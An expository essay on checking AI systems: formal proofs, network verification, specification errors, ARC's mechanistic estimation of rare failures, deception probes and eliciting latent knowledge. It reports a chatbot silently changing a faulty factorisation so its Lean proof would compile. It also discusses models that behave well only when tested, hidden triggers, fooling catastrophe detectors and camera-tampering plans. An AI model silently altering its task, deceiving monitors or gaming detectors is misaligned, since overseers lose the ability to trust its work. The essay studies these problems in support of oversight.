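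A valid Lean proof may not show that the written proof in the paper it accompanies is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, so its formal proof was valid and compiled even though the written proof was still wrong.

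They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper gives an estimate that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers do not claim the written proof is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

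The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative estimate, because the computer never checked that estimate. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about the worst case, so a careful expert can still compare a particular formal statement with a particular theorem.

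Outsiders cannot check a proof that stays private. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Everyone outside the committee largely has to take OpenAI's word for the result.

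### Proving a property of the network

Most AI outputs, such as a valve setting or a label on a medical scan, come without anything like a proof. People can instead try to prove something about the network that produced them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines this task as deciding whether a network's output has a given property for every permitted input. In practice, a verifier searches for counterexamples, and it proves the property if it can rule them all out.

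Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network of this kind takes one number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. The method that takes the least computation, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit in turn. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second unit, *x* − 0.5, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Taking the largest value of the first and the smallest of the second gives *y* ≤ 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is true but too loose to prove the specification, because the method treats the two units as independent, as if *x* could be 1 for the first and at most 0.5 for the second at the same time.

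Splitting the range at *x* = 0.5 solves the problem. On the left half, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. On the right half, both units are active, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, and the specification holds. The verifier has to keep the formulas in terms of *x*, because plain intervals on the right half would again give an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1.

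CROWN, a more precise method, keeps such formulas from the start. It replaces each undecided unit, meaning one whose input could be positive or negative, with straight lines above and below its true output. For any slope λ between 0 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at least λ*z*. In the example this gives

*y* ≤ *x* − λ(*x* − 0.5) ≤ 1 − λ/2.

The bound is 1 again with λ = 0, but exactly 0.5 with λ = 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically, so it could prove the specification without splitting anything.

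In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Branch-and-bound picks an undecided unit, treats "active" and "inactive" as separate cases, and calculates new bounds for each. It drops any case the bounds settle and splits the rest again. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 10 units may produce 1,024 cases and 100 may produce about 10³⁰. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but this isn't guaranteed. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and most experts doubt that one exists.

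A verifier that stops early can still be trusted when it reports success. CROWN's bounds are sound, meaning that the true output never falls outside them. If the bounds are too loose, the result is "unknown", and an overseer has to decide whether to wait, restrict the inputs or reject the system.

### How far these proofs reach

Researchers most often verify local robustness, which requires a network to give the same label to one chosen input, such as a photograph, and to every input within a small fixed distance of it. For networks that control machinery, researchers can instead verify a rule about physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

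Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights, the adjustable numbers set in training, by dividing the work between two graphics processors. But that network had only one hidden layer. When they divided a six-layer network in the same way, the bounds differed by as much as 792 from those calculated on a single processor. These bounds were still sound but had little practical use. A second scheme, which divides only the storage of the weights, reproduced the single-processor bounds exactly. The researchers used it to complete a proof for an image classifier from the 2024 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers.

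Proofs can cover more inputs when the network is small and has a tidy structure. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language descriptions, without training them. They proved 12 of the networks correct on every input in a stated domain, allowing for computer rounding.

| Task | Weights | Inputs covered by the proof |
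|---|---|---|
| Count hydrogen atoms | 127 | Every molecule that obeys stated bonding rules |
| Check a card number | 31,298 | All 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits |
| Check a completed sudoku | 177,878 | All 9⁸¹ filled grids |
| Detect check in chess | 194,618 | Every board with one white king and the kings apart |

Because no computer could try 9⁸¹ grids one at a time, Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed that the weights followed a certain template and then reasoned about the template. For card numbers, they reduced the 10¹⁶ strings to 145 cases. These shortcuts work because the language model wrote networks with simple weights, usually small whole numbers, so we should not expect them to work for a network that has learned its weights from data. The shortcuts also show that some knowledge of the mechanism can make a proof much shorter, which is the idea behind compact proofs.

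A large language model is much harder to verify than any of these, partly because it can receive so many different texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) considers a black-box verifier, which can send texts to the model and read the replies but cannot look inside. The paper notes that in the worst case the verifier must try every text up to the permitted length, because the model could misbehave only on a text the verifier skipped. Most sentences are longer than ten tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, yet a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of up to that length. Trying them all at a billion queries a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

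Random testing is still worthwhile. If 3,000 texts drawn at random produce no failures, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 texts drawn in the same way would cause a failure. But this gives little assurance against a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase, or against a user who searches for such phrases.

A verifier that can read the weights may avoid this limit by ruling out huge numbers of texts at once. One proposal is to train models so that small changes in the input can only cause limited changes in the output. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models because the bounds on each layer multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change can together increase it 1,024-fold, and tightening the bounds makes the model much less capable. They propose converting the model into a weighted automaton, a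 simpler machine with a fixed number of states, for which verification tools already exist. So far they have shown how to do this only for a single-layer model. Their conversion also starts with a table of outputs for every pair of texts up to a chosen length, so the number of entries explodes in much the same way as before.

### When the specification is wrong

Faster computers and better algorithms may extend these proofs to larger networks. They would not help with a mistake in the specification, because a verifier checks the system against the specification without checking that the specification matches what people wanted.

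Suppose *y* in the earlier example is a drug dose in millilitres. The safe limit is 0.06, but someone types 0.6. The proof still succeeds because the true maximum is 0.5, but the certified network can give more than eight times the safe dose. With the correct limit, the verifier would have found a counterexample.

It is hard to write a specification for something that people recognise but cannot define. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels pictures of animals. The network is correct if it labels dogs as dogs, but defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore verify other properties that they can state, such as robustness, or fairness in the sense that certain sensitive features do not affect the network's loan decisions.

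A network can have one of these substitute properties and still lack what people care about. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, a robustness proof may show only that it makes the same mistake on every similar picture. A loan network proven to ignore an applicant's ethnicity may still rely on a postcode that largely reveals it. In both cases the proof is valid and the property is worth having, but people may call the network "verified" and forget which property the proof covers.

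The set of permitted inputs is also part of the specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that their networks give wrong answers without any signal when an input falls outside the proven domain. Their calendar network is correct for every date from 1600 to 2399, but it also returns a day of the week for dates that don't exist. In the first version, one wrong constant shifted every date by one day. Tests exposed the error because people already knew the correct weekdays. If the reference calendar had contained the same error, the network would have passed the tests.

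A specification can even rule nothing out. "Whenever the temperature is above 90 and below 80, the valve stays closed" is true of every controller, because its condition never occurs. Such a contradiction may be hard to spot in a long specification. Engineers can guard against it, though only for failures somebody has already thought of, by running the verifier on a system they know is bad. If that system passes, the specification is missing something.

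People can verify a network's properties without understanding its concepts, but they have to state the harm they want to rule out in terms that they understand and that also connect with the network's inputs and outputs. A person may know what liver damage is, but a network that designs drugs outputs molecules, and no simple rule separates the molecules that damage the liver from the rest. A specification can also refer to the network's internal state, for example by requiring that the network never represent an answer as false while giving it. Someone would then have to find where the network represents falsehood, which is the aim of research on eliciting latent knowledge.

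People may also want to let an AI system write the specification. OpenAI's manuscripts may be an early example of something similar. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at the company thought of some of the questions the model answered, and suspect that the model posed them itself. In mathematics, the worst outcome is probably a correct proof of something uninteresting. But the faulty cubic proof shows how a system that has to produce something a checker accepts can change what it was asked to translate. If a system wrote its own safety specification under similar pressure, the only safeguard left would be people reading that specification.

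### Guaranteed-safe AI

The most ambitious plan for verification comes from a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines what must not happen in that model. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

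For a system that operates the gates of a dam, the world model would describe how rainfall, inflow and gate positions determine the water level. The specification might follow a pattern that Bollig gives for controllers, requiring that whenever the level reaches a critical threshold, it falls below the threshold again soon afterwards. The proof would cover every pattern of rainfall in the model, including floods that have never occurred.

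The argument for this approach is that a proof is easier to check than to find. An AI system far beyond human understanding could design the controller and find the proof, and a simple checker would confirm the proof. Two companies or governments that did not trust each other could run the same check. The guarantee would also hold in situations nobody had tested, which matters if a system might behave differently when watched.

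Critics replied that most of the harms people fear from advanced AI take place in a world that nobody can model well enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that a proof about a description of the world is only as good as the description. People can model a dam fairly well, but even that model may omit debris jamming a gate. Nobody has a model that could predict what an unfamiliar molecule will do in a human body, or how millions of readers will react to a text. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the world's current state.

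Supporters can reply that the guarantee was always relative to the world model. The model can allow for ignorance, for instance by including every flow rate that engineers consider possible, though this makes the controller more cautious. The operators can also monitor whether reality still fits the model and switch to a simple backup if it doesn't. On a smaller scale, a quick test for valid dates keeps the calendar network within the domain covered by its proof. Before the paper appeared, Dalrymple had already set out a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that aimed at particular uses, such as managing energy networks, which are much easier to model than the world as a whole.

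Park has since proposed that AI systems that take part in consequential decisions should put the most important claims into a form that a machine can check. He concedes that a valid proof may rest on false premises or "faithfully answer a badly specified question", but independent experts could examine the premises and the question without having to trust the system's reasoning. This promises less than guaranteed safety, but it could begin with the parts of a decision that people already know how to formalise.

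The replies are convincing for dams and power grids, where engineers already measure the quantities that matter and know which values are dangerous. They are weak for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. Even if AI systems eventually built the missing world models, as supporters might hope, people could not rely on a proof about a model whose concepts they could not grasp, because they would not know what the proof had ruled out.

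## Can an explanation be useful if only a machine can read it?

Some knowledge of a network's mechanism can make a proof about the network much shorter. So far people have supplied that knowledge, but a computer can run the proof even if nobody understands it. An explanation could therefore be a file that no person can read. An algorithm would take the file as input and produce a number for people to use, such as an upper limit on the network's error rate or an estimate of how likely the network is to do something catastrophic.

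*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts explanations that only a machine can read. ARC works on the theory of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully, and it would be satisfied with an explanation as large and incomprehensible as the network. If this worked, it would hardly matter whether a concept was unlearned, unsurveyable or closed, as long as the algorithm could use it.

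### Compact proofs

The best-developed example comes from networks that people can still understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick out the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment K was 4 and each number was between 0 and 63, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

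They then worked out how the networks did it. A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention. In these networks, each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, and the network copied the numbers it attended to into its output. If the input is 40, 41, 40 and 40, the 41 still gets about 53% of the attention, so the network outputs 41.

Each of their proofs has two parts. First, a person writes an argument showing that a program, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns a figure above that network's true accuracy. A computer then runs the program on one particular network. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of operations in that run. The simplest program always returns 0%, which is never too high but is useless. The program that needs the most operations tries all 16.8 million inputs.

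Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs, two of them separate designs and the other 100 variations on a common plan. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It considers only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the worst about how the others relate to them. The shorter proofs also use the way attention grows with the size of a number.

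| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proven (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with two parts of the network simplified | about 2 million | 61.0% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force one, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Across all the strategies, shorter proofs used more knowledge of the mechanism. There was also some evidence that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a better bound for a proof of the same length. An explanation can therefore help shorten a proof or improve its bound, and both effects can be measured whether or not anyone finds the explanation intuitive.

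The bounds get worse because parts of the network look like noise. For example, the attention depended slightly on where a number stood in the sequence. Removing this dependence changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so it wasn't doing anything useful. A proof still has to allow for it, because it might combine harmfully with other parts that look like noise.

Suppose an output includes 10,000 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is rarely more than 2 or 3 away from zero. A network whose correct answer leads by 10 will then almost never make a mistake. But a proof that uses no information about the signs cannot show this, because it must allow for the worst case, in which all the terms have the same sign and add up to 100 or −100. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and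 consider it a key challenge for the method. In one of their short proofs, replacing the tailored treatment of the leftovers with a standard matrix method cut the proven accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% that random guessing would achieve.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, later compared compact proofs with three other interpretability methods. They were responding to cases such as two research groups publishing explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other. They judged the methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and found compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account. One criterion, from Deutsch, is that good explanations are hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalize this as the requirement that no small edit to the explanation should increase log(accuracy) − complexity.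 A computer could check this for an explanation nobody can read, provided it can calculate the complexity. But their verdict is about what makes an explanation good, and it does not shrink the structureless errors.

### Best guesses in place of proofs

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the difficulty of proving that structure is absent. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random gives that figure.

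ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation treats the parts of a network as unrelated by default and yields a best estimate based on the structure people have pointed out so far. It would treat the 10,000 leftover terms as mostly cancelling, but the estimate would change if someone showed that the terms all had the same sign. ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the networks that Gross and colleagues had studied, and the resulting estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Unlike a valid bound, though, an estimate can be too optimistic.

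If people cannot read an explanation, they need another way to tell whether it is any good. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a network's behaviour remains once the explanation is available:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to work out. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, or one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

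The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The top and bottom halves of the circuit also match, except that every AND is swapped for an OR and the NOT gates are arranged so that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. One of the two must then be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. Stating all of this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

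A computer could search for explanations by reducing this total, as training reduces a network's errors. ARC hopes to run the search while the network is being trained. But the circuit is an easy case, because its best explanation is also a proof that a person can follow, and its designer knew there was no more structure to find. Nobody knows how low the total could go for a trained network. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, but that is also hard to measure in a large network.

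### Estimating rare events

ARC mainly wants to use such explanations for low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of an event too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion. An overseer would need to test about a billion random inputs to see it once.

But suppose the disaster requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in 1,000. In 100,000 random inputs, each condition would appear about 100 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within 10% or so. Multiplying the three frequencies gives

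1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

and the overseer gets a usable estimate from one ten-thousandth of the samples, probably without ever seeing the disaster.

The estimate holds only if the conditions are independent. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains a particular phrase that makes all three conditions hold at once. Each condition would then appear about 1.01 times per 1,000 inputs instead of once, a change too small to notice. Yet the disaster would happen about once in 100,000 inputs, some 10,000 times as often as estimated, and there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100,000 inputs would not include the phrase at all. The estimate can also be too high. If the conditions exclude one another, the disaster never happens, and the overseer has merely been too cautious.

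An explanation therefore needs to identify anything that makes the conditions occur together, which measuring each condition separately will not reveal. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes a similar point about analysing a network one neuron at a time. A scheme could lie in how the neurons interact, even though no single neuron can scheme, so ARC wants to break the network into simple, independent pieces. However, training improves a network by making its parts work together, which is a reason to doubt that it will contain many independent pieces.

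*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, which ARC describes as its first empirical paper, tested ways to estimate how often a small transformer would output a particular unlikely token. The models always output the token they rated highest. According to *Low probability estimation*, the page for a talk on this work, methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling, but they did not beat methods that searched for inputs producing the rare token and then corrected for how unusual those inputs were.

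That result counts against the idea that overseers need an explanation, because a search can succeed without one. But the search has to find some of the bad inputs. If the trigger were a random 20-character password, a search that could not tell when it was getting close would do no better than guessing.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since set itself a more exact target. Its matching sampling principle holds that, for any type of network, there is an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling when it has a suitable explanation. ARC sets out the conditions roughly as follows:

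- The explanation is at most about as long as the list of the network's weights.
- The estimator takes no longer than it would take to run the network on *N* random inputs.
- Its average squared error is no more than the variance of the network's output divided by *N*, which is the error that sampling would have.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must derive its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and the explanation so far gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100 in a million, or 0.0001, because it changes its estimate only for the inputs it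 has checked.

That looks absurd if the network in fact always outputs 1. ARC answers that there should then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator will give the right figure once it has that explanation. The strictness is meant to guard against a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, since such a model would fool any method that generalises from tests.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by fixing the explanation first and then choosing a question about the network at random. A list of answers to every possible question would be too long to qualify.

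The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some systems have no structure to exploit. If a network's behaviour depends on 1,024 effectively random results and there is time to check only half of them, no method can do much better than sampling. ARC expects trained networks to have plenty of structure, so an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case should easily outperform it on trained networks. Neither the principle nor that expectation has been proved.

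An explanation that nobody can find would be useless to an overseer. In a second version of the principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm and takes about as long. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small burden if it avoids a catastrophe.

### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's main result of 2026 is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They gave the networks random weights and estimated the average output over random inputs without running the networks.

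Their method, cumulant propagation, describes how the activations at each layer are distributed. Cumulants are summary statistics. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and works through the network to the output, calculating how each set of weights changes them and approximating how each layer of units changes them.

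The simplest case is a single ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. One line of calculus gives this result, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width *n*, their best method needs time proportional to *n*/ε² to get an error of about ε, while sampling needs *n*²/ε². That would suggest up to a 256-fold advantage on a network 256 units wide, though the theorem ignores constant factors. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, high accuracy and units that compute polynomials, which ReLU units do not. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a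 hundredth of the computation.

The new method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in *N*, where *N* is the number of samples. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not tried to optimize it for real hardware.

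This shows that an algorithm can get useful facts about a network's behaviour from its weights alone, including about events nobody has observed. It does not yet show that an unreadable explanation can help, because the random networks had no accompanying explanation. Random weights have almost no structure, so the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to become important during training and hopes an explanation could identify them. It compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the inductive step still to come.

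In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 adjustable numbers, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest item in a list. It says the field is not close to fully understanding even these. ARC's prize contest also uses only random networks for now. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in its later rounds for improved estimation methods.

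### ARC's bets and its critics

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists often find surprising results, but they nearly always explain them eventually. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour. He thinks this is less than 50% likely, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%.

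The first bet is known as the no-coincidence principle, and researchers outside ARC have begun to look for ways to test it. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a type of random network as a test case for ARC's formal version of the principle, because the network's outputs are nearly independent of one another.

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt the second bet. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from reading it than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no search of the finished network would find an explanation. ARC proposes to avoid the problem by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it appears. It admits that its ideas for this are half-baked and that it does not fully understand any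 non-trivial example.

In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like if no person could read it. Christiano replied that it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human, but it should make it possible to estimate how often the program would win from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games. If the program sometimes chose not to play well, the explanation would contain no statement of this in words, but the estimated chance of winning would fall in those positions.

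Schut and colleagues aimed for a very different kind of success when they taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. No player would learn anything from ARC's explanation. An overseer would get a warning but would not learn what was wrong or how to correct it. The warning could justify stopping or restricting the system, and engineers could train the system to bring the number down.

Another commenter objected that the distinctions that matter to people may not be in the model at all. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted, what they were allowed to ask for and who else was affected. The weights determine what the model computes, but not which computations serve people's purposes. ARC largely concedes this in its account of its agenda, writing that the plan needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad,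 and that it has spent very little time on this recently. ARC would therefore face the specification problem too, even if its explanations worked perfectly.

An explanation of a model trained on real data has to take some facts about the world for granted. A language model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because Paris is the capital, and nothing in its weights explains why that is true. But an explanation that also took for granted that the model behaves well when asked to would assume what an overseer wants to check. ARC's answer is to learn about the world from samples and to analyse only the model mechanistically. This division is sensible when the inputs are users' questions, because nobody has shaped those to fool an overseer, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to people. It is much less sensible when the inputs come from other AI systems.

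ARC once hoped to go further and detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, which is called mechanistic anomaly detection. This is part of the broader problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The cameras show the same picture whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with them. Given an explanation of why the picture normally shows a diamond, an algorithm might flag cases where that explanation did not apply. ARC now says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and it has put most of the work on hold.

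### What people would have to trust

Suppose all of this worked, and an overseer learned that a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The overseer could not check the figure by testing the model, and could not read the explanation behind it. To rely on the figure, they would have to trust the estimator, the definition of a catastrophe and the search that produced the explanation.

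The estimator is the easiest of these to check. Experts could study its design, and for random networks they already have a theorem about its accuracy. They could also compare its estimates with sampling for events common enough to observe, or train a model to misbehave on a secret trigger and see whether the estimate rises. These tests would catch many faults. But an event that happens once in 1,000 inputs may have different causes from one that happens once in a billion, so good results on the more common events are limited evidence about the rarer ones.

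The estimate also requires a way to identify catastrophic outputs. ARC suggests building a catastrophe detector out of several existing AI models that investigate each output carefully. It warns that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Even an accurate estimate would then give the chance that the detector raises an alarm rather than the chance of a catastrophe. Training the model to lower that number could even teach it to cause catastrophes that the detector misses.

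Christiano suggests asking how likely it is that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He accepts that this would miss a takeover that an investigation would not reveal. To address this, people could ask what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems and carried out a big investigation at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would be extremely valuable but still far from completely reliable.

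The search is the part people would most have to trust, because ARC does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. Suppose a training process tries many networks and keeps one that misbehaves unusually often. An explaining algorithm that tracks the training can record this fact but may have no short way to prove it. According to ARC, verifying such claims might multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights in the network. With a billion weights, a one-second calculation would then take more than 30 years.

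ARC replies that a solution would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness in training, so nobody would need to verify each explanation. But the guarantee only helps people who know that the explaining algorithm ran as designed. Lean can check a proof even if nobody trusts its source, whereas an explanation of this kind is only as reliable as the process that produced it. If watching the training is necessary, a regulator who receives a finished model would also need a trustworthy record of how the company trained it.

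## Can one fact be read out of a model that is otherwise not understood?

ARC's estimates would describe how a model behaves over many inputs. An overseer may instead want to know one thing about a single reply, such as whether the model believes what it wrote. If the answer is in the activations, the overseer could read it there without explaining the rest of the model. People can understand that a statement is false even if the model reached that belief through concepts nobody can grasp.

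It isn't obvious what it means for a model to believe something. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. A lie is then a statement that contradicts that belief, so a model that is mistaken is not lying.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train one to detect deception:

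1. Collect about 200 simple factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Present each statement to the model as its own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer while the model processes the reply. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot learn from whether the finished sentence is true.
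4. Have a computer choose the weights that best separate the two groups of activations.

To use the probe, an overseer records the activations for a new reply, averages them and calculates the score. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

Natarajan and colleagues choose the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them until 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *a* + *b*)) is close to 1 for deceptive activations *a* and close to 0 for honest ones. Al Zami and colleagues mostly use a simpler method. They take the average activation from deceptive role-play and subtract the average from honest role-play:

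*d* = (average deceptive activation) − (average honest activation)

score(*a*) = (*d* · *a*) / |*d*|,

where |*d*| is the length of *d*.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two honest replies give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). Two deceptive replies give (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). The difference between the averages is *d* = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the score is 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂. The honest replies score 2.2 and 3.4, and the deceptive ones score 7.2 and 8.4. The threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores is 5.3. A new reply at (4, 5) scores 6.4, which is above the threshold, so it raises the alarm.

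Suppose the first number tracks lying and the second tracks whether the reply denies something. Both deceptive replies happened to be denials, so the probe learned to use both numbers. An honest denial at (2, 6) scores 6.0 and raises a false alarm, while a lie at (5, 2) that denies nothing scores 4.6 and goes undetected. A probe that used only the first number would have classified both new replies correctly, but it would have separated the four training replies just as well as the first probe did, so the training data can't show which probe is better.

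### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses ARC's example of a diamond in a vault to describe the same difficulty for systems far more capable than people. An AI system guards the diamond by operating complicated machinery. A predictor uses the video so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. The system then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

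The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly. It therefore has latent knowledge, knowledge that its output does not reveal. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Engineers could train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

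At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in training. The direct translator puts the information in the predictor into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
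| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two situations correctly, and both reporters give the right answer in them. The reporters differ only in the third, which people cannot label reliably. If the training data includes a hidden theft that someone has labelled "yes", training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

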